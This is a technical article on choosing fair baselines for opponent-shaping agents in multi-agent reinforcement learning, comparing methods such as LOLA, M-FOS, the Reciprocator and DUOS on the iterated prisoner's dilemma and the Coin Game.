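# Choosing baselines for agents meant to induce cooperation in other learning agents

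## The games, the learners and the uses of a baseline

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn at the same time by trial and error. Each adjusts its policy (the rule that turns what it observes into actions) to collect more reward. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In these games, agents that learn independently tend to learn to defect, so they all score poorly. Researchers have therefore built agents that steer what the others learn. This is called opponent shaping, although the "opponent" can be any other learner.

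To show that an agent induces cooperation, its designers compare its results with those of another method, called the baseline. Choosing a baseline is difficult because the candidates have different advantages. Some read the opponent's parameters, some train beforehand on thousands of new opponents, some can pay or fine the other players, and some start with a cooperative policy. How much these differences matter depends on the game, how the agents learn, and what the comparison is meant to show.

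### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) repeats this with the same pair. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gave the version that several later papers copy. Both players get -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -3. In any round, a player therefore earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, and 2 more if the other cooperates than if the other defects.

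Most work on this game uses memory-one policies, which look only at the previous round. Five probabilities describe such a policy completely: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For a policy that always defects, all five are zero. Tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is also memory-one. Restricting policies this way lets a formula give each player's expected return exactly, so learners can follow exact gradients instead of noisy estimates from play.

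Foerster and colleagues report a normalised discounted return,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\gamma$, which they set to 0.96, makes later rounds count for less. The factor in front puts the result back on the scale of a single round. A score near -1 in a match between two copies of the same method therefore means nearly unbroken mutual cooperation, and one near -2 means mutual defection.

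Scores between -2 and -1 are harder to interpret. A pair at about -1.5 may be taking turns exploiting each other, or cooperating in half the rounds and defecting together in the rest. The score may also be an average over training runs, only half of which reached cooperation. A score outside this range points to exploitation, because a player can score above -1 only by sometimes defecting against a cooperator, and below -2 only by sometimes cooperating with a defector. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article on the shaping method M-FOS, reports that M-FOS scores above -1 against every other method in its table and that a naive learner scores below -2 against M-FOS. One player's score is therefore not enough to establish cooperation.

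Some newer papers use other payoffs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, award 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Doubling an old score and adding 5 almost converts it, but not quite:

| Own move / other's move | Foerster and colleagues | Doubled, plus 5 | Lee and colleagues |
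|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | -1 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect / defect | -2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect / cooperate | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate / defect | -3 | -1 | 0 |

A player who cooperates while the other defects is penalised relatively less under the newer payoffs, so no linear formula can convert scores exactly. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average -1.5 under the old payoffs, which converts linearly to 2, but they would earn 2.5 under the newer ones. An exact conversion needs the frequency of each of the four outcomes. Even that only rescores past behaviour, and agents that had learned under the other payoffs might have behaved differently.

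The score also depends on the period it covers. Foerster and colleagues report returns at the end of training, while Lee and colleagues average the reward over a whole lifetime. A lifetime is one full run of learning from a fresh policy, which in their tournament lasts 50 matches of 20 rounds. A pair that learns to cooperate late can therefore have good returns at the end of training but a mediocre lifetime average.

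### The Coin Game

In the IPD, cooperation is a single labelled action. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced the Coin Game, which has the same conflict but where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

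The tournament's results look much like a prisoner's dilemma. When two cooperative policies played each other, each scored 68 points, while two selfish ones scored 2 each. When a selfish policy played a cooperative one, the selfish policy scored 109 and the cooperative one scored -56.

Selfish pairs finish so close to zero because each player's gains and losses cancel on average. Suppose both players grab every coin they can, at equal speed, and the colours are random. A player gains 1 for each coin it picks up. Each coin the opponent picks up has an even chance of being the player's own colour, in which case the player loses 2, so the average loss is 1 per coin.

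That arithmetic helps resolve a discrepancy in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024), which introduces the Reciprocator, an agent with an added internal reward for returning help with help and harm with harm. The paper gives the penalty for a taken coin as -1 in the text but -2 in a figure caption. It also states that collecting coins indiscriminately yields zero on average, which is true only if the penalty is -2. With a penalty of -1, two greedy players would each gain an average of half a point per coin they collect, and taking the other's coin would no longer reduce their combined total. The -1 is probably a slip, but anyone who rebuilds the experiment should check the penalty in the released code before comparing scores.

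Board size, coin supply, episode length and score units need checking as well as the penalty. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a 5×5 board with at most one coin on it, and their training games last 500 steps on average. Lee and colleagues use a 3×3 board whose edges wrap around, with one coin of each colour always present and episodes of 16 steps, and they report reward per step. Zhou and colleagues report totals over 32 steps. Dividing totals by the number of steps puts the scores in the same units, but the games still differ because coins are easier to reach on the smaller board.

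### Naive learners

The standard opponent in this literature, and the commonest baseline, is the naive learner (NL): an agent that improves its own return while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster and colleagues define it by its update. If $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two players' policy parameters and $V^1$ is player 1's expected discounted return, then at each step $i$ a naive player 1 moves to

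$$\theta^1_{i+1} = \theta^1_i + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1_i} V^1(\theta^1_i, \theta^2_i),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. The gradient runs over the player's own parameters only, and $\theta^2$ enters as a constant. What the update leaves out is that the opponent is learning too, and that what it learns depends on how player 1 behaves. LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues propose, adds a term for exactly that effect.

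Two naive learners usually end in mutual defection. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent has cooperated and with probability $q$ after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by $2(p-q)$, discounted by $\gamma$. The agent therefore gains from cooperating only if $2\gamma(p-q) > 1$, which means that with $\gamma$ at 0.96 the gap between $p$ and $q$ has to exceed 0.52. Two newly initialised policies that respond to the previous round almost at random have a gap close to zero, so both gradients favour defection. As a result, $p$ falls along with $q$, and the gap rarely widens. Once both players always defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

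Experiments also show naive learners failing to cooperate. In Foerster and colleagues' IPD, pairs of naive learners with exact gradients averaged -1.98 over 50 training runs. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried a version that should have favoured cooperation: the learners started each game as though both had just cooperated, and they could represent tit-for-tat. Cooperation still emerged robustly only when the reward for defecting was so low that cooperating was the better move in every round, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. While it was a dilemma, the learners failed to find a cooperative policy reliably, even though they could represent one.

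"Naive" describes what the agent fails to anticipate, not how much it knows. In Lee and colleagues' matrix games, the naive learner receives the opponent's actual policy and takes an exact gradient step after each match, which is more information than an ordinary player would have. In their Coin Game, it runs proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that estimates its updates from sampled play. Step size also matters, and in their tournaments Lee and colleagues deliberately use a naive learner that learns faster than any used to train their own method. Two papers that report results "against a naive learner" may have used quite different opponents, so a comparison should state the algorithm, the step size and what information the learner receives.

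### Learning at the same time

In simultaneous learning, both agents update their policies during the same run, and neither can reset the other. An agent has to influence its opponent while still learning its own policy, and its early mistakes stay in the opponent's history.

Lerer and Peysakhovich study a different setting, in which the agent trains before it plays. Their agent, amTFT, learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then plays a single game with an unknown partner. It uses the cooperative policy when the partner behaves well and the defecting one when the partner behaves badly. In one further experiment, the partner learned to cooperate while amTFT stayed fixed, so this was not simultaneous learning either.

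M-FOS belongs to a third regime, in which an agent trains against many opponents that can be reset. It plays through an opponent's entire learning run, resets the opponent to a fresh policy, and repeats until it has learned how such opponents respond to its actions over time. Zhou and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the agents' interests partly conflict, because a real opponent would not agree to be reset.

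A method can also fall under different regimes before and during the scored run. DUOS, the method of Lee and colleagues, first learns an update rule over many lifetimes. It then freezes the rule, and a policy with random starting values uses that rule to learn alongside the opponent. Only the scored run is simultaneous learning, so a claim about "simultaneous learning" should include what each agent did beforehand.

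### Four uses of a baseline

Papers use the one word "baseline" for methods that do four different jobs.

A baseline can serve as a rival that replaces the proposed method against the same opponents, to test which of the two does better. Most readers have this use in mind, and unequal access undermines it more than any other use.

A control isolates one ingredient. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies shaping to large language models, the researchers first train two naive learners against each other to see what happens without any shaping. They then replace one of the two with a shaper and keep the other's configuration unchanged. Lee and colleagues offer a narrower control. Against DUOS, a naive learner had cooperated in 92.9% of rounds by the end of a lifetime. When they replayed the lifetimes with DUOS frozen at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner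 cooperated in only 14.1%. DUOS's final policy does not produce the cooperation by itself, so the changes in its policy along the way must matter. (DUOS itself cooperated in just 16.4% of rounds. The control explains how it influenced the opponent, and the outcome was exploitation, not mutual cooperation.)

A ceiling shows how much there is to gain, and is usually a pair of agents that both train on the group's total reward. In the Coin Game of Lerer and Peysakhovich, that pair earned 68 points each against 2 for selfish training, and two amTFT agents earned 63, so amTFT closed about 92% of the gap. The ceiling is a reference point rather than a competing method, because its agents have no dilemma to solve when each already values the other's points as its own, and their scores collapse against a selfish partner. A ceiling found by training is also only an estimate, since the training may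 have missed better joint play. In the IPD, the ceiling is known to be exactly -1 each.

The last use of a baseline is as an opponent that the proposed method tries to influence, so the baseline's own behaviour is what to measure. The same learner can be both an opponent of this kind and a rival in one tournament. In Lee and colleagues' IPD tournament, the naive learner averaged 1.64 per round as an entrant and came eighth of nine. As DUOS's opponent, it earned 0.90 while DUOS earned 3.96.

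M-FOS shows how a method can be unfair in one of these uses and right in another. Zhou and colleagues ran it in their IPD tournament, where M-FOS earned -0.65 against a naive learner and the Reciprocator earned -1.03. Read as a contest between rivals, that is a clear win for M-FOS. But Zhou and colleagues note that M-FOS relies on "extensive liberties", among them thousands of parallel training runs against its opponents, while the Reciprocator has only the run in progress. The gap between -0.65 and -1.03 may come from the practice as much as from the method, and it cannot support a claim about which agent learns better within a single run. (The naive learner, incidentally, earned -1.88 with M-FOS and -1.06 with the Reciprocator, so the ranking reverses if the aim is to leave both players well off.)

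M-FOS can also serve as an opponent to test whether the Reciprocator resists exploitation. Its extra practice is then a reason to include it, because such a test should use the strongest exploiter available. M-FOS earned -0.98 to the Reciprocator's -1.06, a lead of 0.08, compared with its lead of 1.23 over the naive learner. This is good evidence that the Reciprocator resists exploitation, though only by M-FOS as trained in that experiment. The exploiter's training matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues suspect that the M-FOS in their own tournament learned mainly to exploit naive learners, which were its only training opponents, so an agent that resisted it would have passed a much easier test.

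## Deciding what the comparison must hold equal

M-FOS earned more than the Reciprocator against a naive learner, but only M-FOS had trained for thousands of runs beforehand. A designer has to decide which advantages each agent may have before running such a comparison. Zhou and colleagues state the rule they used to choose their baselines, which is a good starting point, partly because of what it omits.

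### A published selection rule

The final version of the Reciprocator paper (Zhou et al., NeurIPS 2024 main track, revised January 2025) selects baselines that try to shape other agents' policies during simultaneous learning and do so "without modifications to the environment". Four methods enter the IPD tournament on these criteria: the naive learner, LOLA, M-MAML, and M-FOS. LOLA works out how the opponent's next learning step will respond to its own policy, using the opponent's gradients or a model of its parameters. M-MAML learns starting parameters that will perform well once both players begin to update.

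The methods left out, and the reasons, are scattered over several parts of the paper:

| Left out | What it does | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Learns to pay other agents for helpful behaviour | Needs extra actions that change other agents' rewards |
| Learning to penalise | Learns to fine other agents | Same as for LIO |
| LOQA | Shapes an opponent through estimates of how it values its actions | Seeks a final policy that does well after training; has only shaped copies of itself |
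| amTFT | Switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy learned beforehand | None stated, one implied |
| Meta-MAPG (Coin Game only) | Takes both players' future updates into account, as M-MAML does, but learns from sampled play | Poor results in another team's paper |
| LOLA-DICE (Coin Game only) | Estimates LOLA's update from sampled play | Same as for Meta-MAPG |

The reason against using amTFT as a baseline is only implied. The Reciprocator borrows amTFT's running tally of what the opponent has gained, and when Zhou and colleagues explain this, they mention that amTFT measures the gain against a cooperative policy "known *a priori*". A reader can infer that a method given such a policy has a head start, but the paper never draws that conclusion. Its first version, from June 2024, describes the same tally without the phrase "known *a priori*".

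The first version also differs in its selection rule and in how it classifies LIO. In it, Zhou and colleagues require only that a baseline shape others during simultaneous learning, with no condition on the environment, and they list LIO as an opponent-shaping method. LIO therefore qualified under the original wording, even though elsewhere in that version they object to its extra actions. Both versions use the same baselines, so the environment clause added later describes a choice they had already made.

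The objection to LOLA also changed between versions. In the first version, it was that LOLA and its two successors, POLA and COLA, had only worked against plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. In the final version, it is that LOLA needs the opponent's gradients or parameters. Neither version explains why the tournament includes LOLA but not POLA or COLA, which meet both clauses of the rule as well as LOLA does.

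### Testing the rule for consistency

Strictly, the naive learner doesn't satisfy the rule for choosing rivals, because it doesn't try to shape other agents. It still belongs in the tournament as a control and an opponent, roles the rule doesn't cover.

M-FOS is harder to classify. It satisfies the rule during the scored run, because it changes its behaviour while the opponent learns. But it learned to do this against opponents it could reset, a requirement that Zhou and colleagues call unrealistic. The list of baselines is consistent only if "during simultaneous learning" refers to the scored run alone. M-FOS then qualifies, while LOQA and amTFT do not, because their policies have stopped learning by the time they are scored. If the phrase also covers training before that run, M-FOS must be excluded too.

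A drawback of the narrow reading is that the rule then limits neither preparation nor information. The abstract criticises earlier methods for "privileged access to opponents' learning algorithms" and for the amount of experience they need, yet the tournament includes LOLA, which has such access, and M-FOS, which needs that much experience. Including them is still reasonable, since strong competition makes a good result more convincing. But readers can't use the rule to judge which results are convincing.

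The rule doesn't explain the two exclusions in the Coin Game, since Meta-MAPG and LOLA-DICE satisfy both clauses. Zhou and colleagues leave them out because *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu et al., 2022) found that neither achieved significant results in the game, even with a simplified reward that both players shared. This makes some sense, because a shared reward removes the dilemma, so a method that fails under it probably can't learn to collect coins well, let alone influence the other player.

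Still, the finding is based on how one other team ran those methods. Leaving them out matters little if Yu and colleagues ran them well, since the Reciprocator would presumably have beaten them, but if the methods were run badly, the Coin Game results lack two serious competitors. Researchers would normally check that a qualifying method's implementation works and then report its score, even if the score is poor.

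These exclusions also leave the Coin Game with few baselines. Zhou and colleagues ran only two of the four admitted baselines on it, the naive learner and M-FOS. M-MAML differentiates an exact formula for the return, which is available in a matrix game but not on a grid. For LOLA, they only quoted a score from its own paper, about 2 points per 32 steps for the version that models its opponent, compared with about 8 for a pair of Reciprocators.

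### Five conditions

The published rule fixes when the agents learn and what actions they have. The objections that Zhou and colleagues raise elsewhere concern what LOLA knows, what amTFT starts with and how much M-FOS practises. Put together, these give five conditions that a comparison can hold equal:

1. Learning regime: which agents learn during the scored run, and whether one can reset another.
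2. Information about the opponent: its actions, policy, payoffs and learning rule.
3. Available actions: the game's own moves, or also payments and fines.
4. Prior policies: whether an agent starts from random behaviour or from something already useful.
5. Experience and compute: how much play, training and tuning each method gets, before the scored run and during it.

The conditions apply to the methods being compared, each of which plays the same role against the same opponents. The designer may give those opponents any advantage, as long as it is the same for every method.

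When a method and its baseline have unequal resources, the result is informative only if the one with less wins. A method's win with fewer resources is evidence for it, and its loss with more is evidence against it. If the one with more wins, the extra resources may explain the result.

In the IPD tournament of Zhou and colleagues, the Reciprocator's results against the naive learner are much better evidence for it than its loss to M-FOS is against it. The Reciprocator earned -1.03 against the naive learner, while M-MAML earned -1.25 and LOLA -1.30, even though both had advantages it lacked. LOLA could differentiate through the naive learner's update, and its assumption about how the opponent learns was correct. M-MAML had starting parameters prepared for the purpose. The naive learner also did better with the Reciprocator, earning -1.06, compared with -1.28 with M-MAML and -1.52 with LOLA.

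This reasoning can fail in two ways. First, an apparent advantage may not be real. LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the Reciprocator's complicated and noisy learning rule makes this false. When LOLA plays a Reciprocator, it therefore predicts its opponent's next step using the wrong model. Beating LOLA in that match is a smaller achievement than beating an opponent whose model is accurate.

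The other is that each method may have an advantage the other lacks. If the proposed method has more practice than the baseline but less information, it could win because of the practice or lose because of the missing information, so neither result would show which method is better. A win counts fully only if the baseline has at least as much as the proposed method on all five conditions, which happens less often than one might expect.

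A designer can sometimes measure how much an advantage helps by running the same method with and without it. Lee and colleagues come close to this with M-FOS. The standard version receives the opponent's policy after each match, while a second version, M-FOS-H, receives only the moves of the last match. The standard version averaged about 0.2 more per round in the IPD but slightly less in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game. The versions also process their input differently, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the information helps, but it does suggest that the benefit depends on the game.

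### What a violation does to a result

Differences in learning regime tend to change what a comparison measures. A score taken after training measures how good the finished policy is, while a score taken during learning also counts the agent's mistakes along the way. If the learner earns a lower average reward than the finished policy, its first matches may account for the whole gap, and if it earns a higher one despite those matches, the result is impressive. A win for the finished policy mainly shows that training beforehand is useful. Resets make the difference larger, because an agent that can reset its opponent can try a threat, watch it fail and try another on an opponent with no memory of the first. In the scored run it uses only the threat that worked.

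Unequal actions distort the comparison more, because the two methods no longer play the same game. In the IPD, an agent that can fine its opponent slightly more than 1 for each defection removes the gain from defecting, and with it the dilemma. If this agent beats one that has only the ordinary moves, the result mostly shows that fines work. If it loses, it has done so despite playing an easier game. An agent that induces as much cooperation without fines as another does with them has done impressively well, provided both results are measured in the original payoffs.

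A prior policy that already cooperates saves an agent little learning in the IPD but a great deal in the Coin Game, where a learner starting from random moves must first learn to reach coins and then learn that leaving some of them alone can increase its reward. A learner that loses to amTFT in the Coin Game may have spent most of the run learning behavior that amTFT had from the start. When the proposed method has the head start, researchers can easily correct for this by starting the baseline from the same policy, and if the gap then disappears, the prior policy was responsible for it.

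Experience is the hardest condition to keep equal, partly because its units can be unclear. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues report that the Reciprocator needed 32,000 steps of the Coin Game to shape a naive learner and that M-FOS needed 512,000. The 32,000 must count the steps in a single copy of the game, because the final version gives a batch size of 2,048, meaning that the agents play 2,048 copies between updates. At 32 steps a game, one batch is already 65,536 steps. If the batch size was the same in both versions, the Reciprocator's total was about 65 million steps. M-FOS may still have needed sixteen times as much. But for someone planning to use the Reciprocator against an opponent that exists only once, the 65 million total is the relevant figure.

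A comparison by Lee and colleagues shows how easily experience can decide a close result. They trained a version of DUOS purely against copies of itself and compared it with M-FOS trained largely the same way. In both games, the method with more self-play lifetimes won by 0.009 on their normalised scale. M-FOS had about 11 times as many in the IPD and won 1.028 to 1.019, while DUOS had about 270 times as many in the Coin Game and won 1.257 to 1.248. Lee and colleagues say that each method had its own recipe and budget, so readers can't tell from either win which method is better.

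Tuning also gives a method experience with a game, so the comparison should account for it. In the Reciprocator paper, Zhou and colleagues set the weight of the agent's added internal reward to 5 in the IPD and 1 in the Coin Game, and they list hand-picked weights among the method's limitations. For M-FOS, they kept the settings from the original code. These details don't show whether a few trial runs would have helped M-FOS, but a method tuned for each game has had some practice that one with inherited settings lacks. In a fair comparison, every method gets the same number of tuning runs, or the paper at least reports how many each one had.

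### What each method receives in one tournament

Lee and colleagues do something that would settle many arguments if it were routine. Their preprint on DUOS has a table of what each method receives at deployment, meaning during the scored run. A few of the entrants need a word of introduction. SHAPER and COALA-PG are, like M-FOS, trained over many opponents' lifetimes, but they act on their own history. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are versions of LOLA and POLA that estimate the opponent's policy from its moves. The asterisks mark versions that Lee and colleagues built themselves. For the matrix games, the table comes to this:

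| Method | Opponent's moves | Opponent's policy | Opponent's payoffs | Assumed learning rule | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Last match | No | No | None | Own payoffs and policy |
| M-FOS | No | Yes | No | None | Own policy |
| M-FOS-H | Last match | No | No | None | Own policy |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG* | Every round | No | No | None | None |
| LOLA-OM, POLA-OM* | Last match | Estimated | Yes | Naive learner | Exact returns |
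| Reciprocator | In practice matches | Yes | Yes | None | 2,048 practice matches per update |
| Naive learner | No | Yes | No | None | Exact returns |

A "yes" under policy means the method receives the opponent's memory-one policy, or a memory-one approximation if the opponent has a longer memory, as SHAPER does.

The Reciprocator received more than any other entrant in this tournament: the opponent's policy, the opponent's payoffs, and 2,048 unscored practice matches of 20 rounds for every update. That is 40,960 practice rounds per update, while a whole lifetime has only 1,000 scored rounds. This is surprising because Zhou and colleagues present the Reciprocator in their abstract as a "learning rule-agnostic and sample-efficient alternative" to earlier shapers, and they conclude that it needs fewer assumptions than existing methods.

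Part of this comes from fitting the method into a different format. Zhou and colleagues also used a batch size of 2,048 when their agents learned from sampled play, which is presumably where the number of practice matches comes from. In their experiments, both agents play the whole batch between updates, so those matches are an ordinary part of the run. In the tournament of Lee and colleagues, agents update after a single match, which is far too little data for the Reciprocator's training method. The missing matches have to be simulated against a copy of the opponent, and building that copy requires the opponent's policy.

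The Reciprocator already needed this data in the original set-up, though, where the opponent has to keep its policy fixed for 2,048 games between updates. Few real opponents would do that. Zhou and colleagues also stated from the start that every agent sees every agent's rewards, which the Reciprocator needs to work out how its actions affect the opponent's return. The narrower claim in the abstract still holds. The Reciprocator assumes nothing about how its opponent learns, which is consistent with the table.

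DUOS seems to receive little by comparison, although SHAPER and COALA-PG* receive even less because neither gets its own payoff matrix. But the table covers only the scored run. According to Lee and colleagues' listed settings, DUOS had trained on roughly a million lifetimes of the IPD before the tournament, not counting the training of special opponents meant to exploit it. M-FOS had trained on about 4 million and SHAPER on about 10 million. The Reciprocator, LOLA-OM, POLA-OM* and the naive learner had no training beforehand.

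DUOS came first in the IPD and the Reciprocator came seventh of nine. We can't rank the two from this result, because DUOS had far more preparation but less information in the scored run. The comparison with LOLA-OM is easier to interpret. Neither LOLA-OM nor the Reciprocator had prior training, and LOLA-OM came second even though it had to estimate the policy that the Reciprocator was given. The Reciprocator therefore did worse with more information, at least when measured by an agent's own reward rather than by how much cooperation it induces.

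The lower half of the table covers the Coin Game, where the same methods have different entries. None of them receives the opponent's policy. M-FOS and the Reciprocator see both players' rewards, while DUOS, SHAPER and the naive learner see only what happens on the board and their own rewards. Because a method's access can change from one experiment to another, a designer has to fill in the conditions separately for each game.

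### Filling in the conditions for one claim

Suppose a team wants to write that "our agent induces cooperation in unknown learners". The word "learners" means that the opponents must update during the scored run. "Unknown" restricts what the agent may know and how it may have practised. "Induces" requires a control, to show that the same opponents don't cooperate without the agent. The five conditions then read as follows:

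| Condition | What the claim allows | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning regime | Opponents learn throughout the run and nobody resets them; the agent may have trained beforehand on other kinds of learner | Testing only on the kind of learner used in training |
| Information | The agent's own rewards and the moves that any player can see | The opponent's policy, gradients or learning rule; its payoffs too, unless they are public |
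| Actions | The game's own moves | Payments or fines |
| Prior policies | Random starting behaviour, or the same starting policy for every rival | A cooperative policy for the proposed agent only |
| Experience and compute | Play against this opponent in the scored run only; equal budgets for earlier training and tuning | Practice against the opponent or a copy of it |

The line on payoffs requires a decision because the claim can be read in two ways. A team might mean that the agent knows the game but not the other player, in which case every baseline may have the payoff matrix. Or it might mean that the agent doesn't know what the other player wants. The second claim is stronger, and under it the comparison with the Reciprocator and LOLA-OM would no longer be on equal terms.

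Once the list is filled in, choosing baselines is fairly mechanical. SHAPER is an equal comparison if it trains on the same learners as the proposed agent and for as long. M-FOS with the opponent's policy and the Reciprocator with its practice matches both have advantages that the claim doesn't allow. They can still be included, but while beating them strengthens the claim, losing to them doesn't weaken it. A naive learner that takes exact gradient steps also has more than the claim allows when it takes the proposed agent's place, but it is acceptable as an opponent.

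Existing results satisfy the first item on the list least well. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS, M-FOS and SHAPER had all trained against naive learners, so the naive learner in the scored run was a familiar kind of opponent. Only their matches against other entrants, such as LOLA-OM or the Reciprocator, come close to testing them against an unknown learner.

The Reciprocator has no such problem, because it doesn't train beforehand, but it has been tested against few kinds of learner. Zhou and colleagues list features that make modern learners hard to model, including step sizes that adapt separately for each parameter, learning from stored past experience, and bonuses for unpredictable behaviour. An opponent pool for "unknown learners" should vary all of these. In the Coin Game, Zhou and colleagues pair the Reciprocator with a naive learner trained by PPO and with another Reciprocator.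 Those experiments support a claim about inducing cooperation in a PPO learner, in a game where the agent can see its opponent's rewards.

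## Comparing with LOLA and its successors

LOLA is the oldest opponent-shaping method, and both tournaments discussed so far include a version of it. It is complicated to use as a baseline because several algorithms with quite different requirements share the name, and each can be strong or weak depending on a number the experimenter picks. Both complications come from how LOLA computes its update.

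### The update

A naive learner's gradient treats the opponent's parameters $\theta^2$ as a constant. LOLA instead evaluates player 1's return at the parameters the opponent would have after one naive step of its own. Foerster and colleagues write that step as

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2),$$

where $\eta$, the look-ahead step, sets how far LOLA expects the opponent to move. If the move is small, a first-order expansion gives

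$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The last term is the effect of the opponent's step on player 1's return. Player 1 can influence it, because the direction in which the opponent learns depends on how player 1 plays. LOLA therefore differentiates through $\Delta\theta^2$ with respect to $\theta^1$. (Foerster and colleagues hold the other factor, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, fixed at this point.) The resulting change in player 1's parameters is

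$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The first part is the naive learner's update. The second contains the cross-derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, which measures how a change in player 1's policy would change the opponent's learning step. Multiplying it by $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ favours policy changes that make the step better for player 1. All of the shaping comes from this product. In the IPD, a player who cooperates more often after the opponent has cooperated makes cooperation more profitable for the opponent. The opponent's gradient then shifts towards cooperation, which raises player 1's payoff by 2 a round. The naive learner's update leaves out this effect.

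Predicting the opponent's step is not enough to induce cooperation. LookAhead, an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, predicts the step but treats it as constant when computing the gradient, so the cross-derivative disappears. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LookAhead ends in unconditional defection in the IPD.

### A toy case

A game with one number per player shows how much depends on $\eta$. Player 1 chooses $x$, player 2 chooses $y$, and their returns are

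$$V^1 = 2y-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2,\qquad V^2=-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-x)^2.$$

Player 1 wants $y$ to be high but loses reward by moving $x$ away from zero. Player 2 only wants to match $x$, so player 1 can raise $y$ by raising $x$ first.

A naive player 1 follows the gradient $-x$ and settles at $x=0$. Player 2 follows it there, and player 1 earns 0. For LOLA, $\partial V^1/\partial y$ is 2 and the cross-derivative is 1, so the gradient becomes $-x+2\eta$ and LOLA settles at $x=2\eta$. Player 2 again matches it, and player 1 earns $4\eta-2\eta^2$:

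| Look-ahead step $\eta$ | Where $x$ and $y$ settle | Player 1's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | -6 |

The best result against this opponent is 2, and LOLA gets it only at $\eta=1$. Above $\eta=2$, LOLA does worse than a naive learner. A new method that earned 1 in this game would beat LOLA if the experimenter had set $\eta$ below about 0.29 or above about 1.71, and would lose to it in between.

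Setting $\eta$ to the opponent's true step size doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 takes steps of 0.1, LOLA with $\eta=0.1$ predicts the next step perfectly but earns only 0.38, because it accounts for only one step of a response that continues for many. Over time $y$ moves as far as $x$ does, and $\eta=1$ happens to match that total response. With $\eta=3$, LOLA acts as though $y$ would move three units for every unit $x$ moves.

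An experimenter who uses LOLA as a rival should therefore try a range of values of $\eta$ and report the best one. Including $\eta=0$ gives a useful control, since LOLA is then exactly a naive learner. Values from other papers don't carry over if the payoffs differ. The naive part of the update contains one return and the shaping part contains the product of two. Dividing every payoff by three therefore cuts the naive part to a third and the shaping part to a ninth, so $\eta$ would have to triple to restore the balance.

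### The original results in the IPD

LOLA's first results were a large improvement on earlier methods. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged -1.06 over 50 training runs, against -1.98 for naive pairs. By the end of training, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. With gradients estimated from sampled play, LOLA pairs averaged -1.17 and their probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4%.

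A second set of experiments mixed the methods:

| Player / opponent | Player's return | Opponent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive / naive | -1.99 | -1.99 |
| LOLA / naive | -1.28 | -1.54 |
| LOLA / LOLA | -1.04 | -1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA / LOLA | -1.17 | -1.14 |

A player gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether the other player is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. The naive learner also gains from playing against a LOLA agent, although the pair stays well short of full cooperation. Second-order LOLA models its opponent as a LOLA agent rather than a naive learner. Even against a LOLA agent, where that model was correct, it earned less than ordinary LOLA did.

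LOLA also had the highest average return in a round robin against four older algorithms: two kinds of Q-learner, policy hill-climbing, and a variant of hill-climbing that learns faster when it is losing. None of the four is designed to shape its opponent, so the win is little evidence of how LOLA compares with later shapers.

The mixed pairing is a useful check for anyone who re-runs LOLA. Zhou and colleagues' scores for it, -1.30 and -1.52, are each within 0.02 of the original, so their LOLA was probably working as intended in that match. The agreement does not show whether either team had found the best $\eta$.

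### Exact, sampled and modelled versions

The original results came from more than one algorithm, and a paper that reports a win over "LOLA" should specify the version:

| Version | What it takes from the opponent | Where its gradients come from | Claim that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOLA | Policy parameters and payoffs | A formula for both players' returns | An agent with less information does as well in a matrix game |
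| LOLA-PG, LOLA-DiCE | Policy parameters and rewards | Sampled games | The same, in a game without such a formula |
| LOLA-OM | Moves and rewards | Either of the above, through a fitted model of the opponent | An agent shapes opponents whose parameters it can't read |
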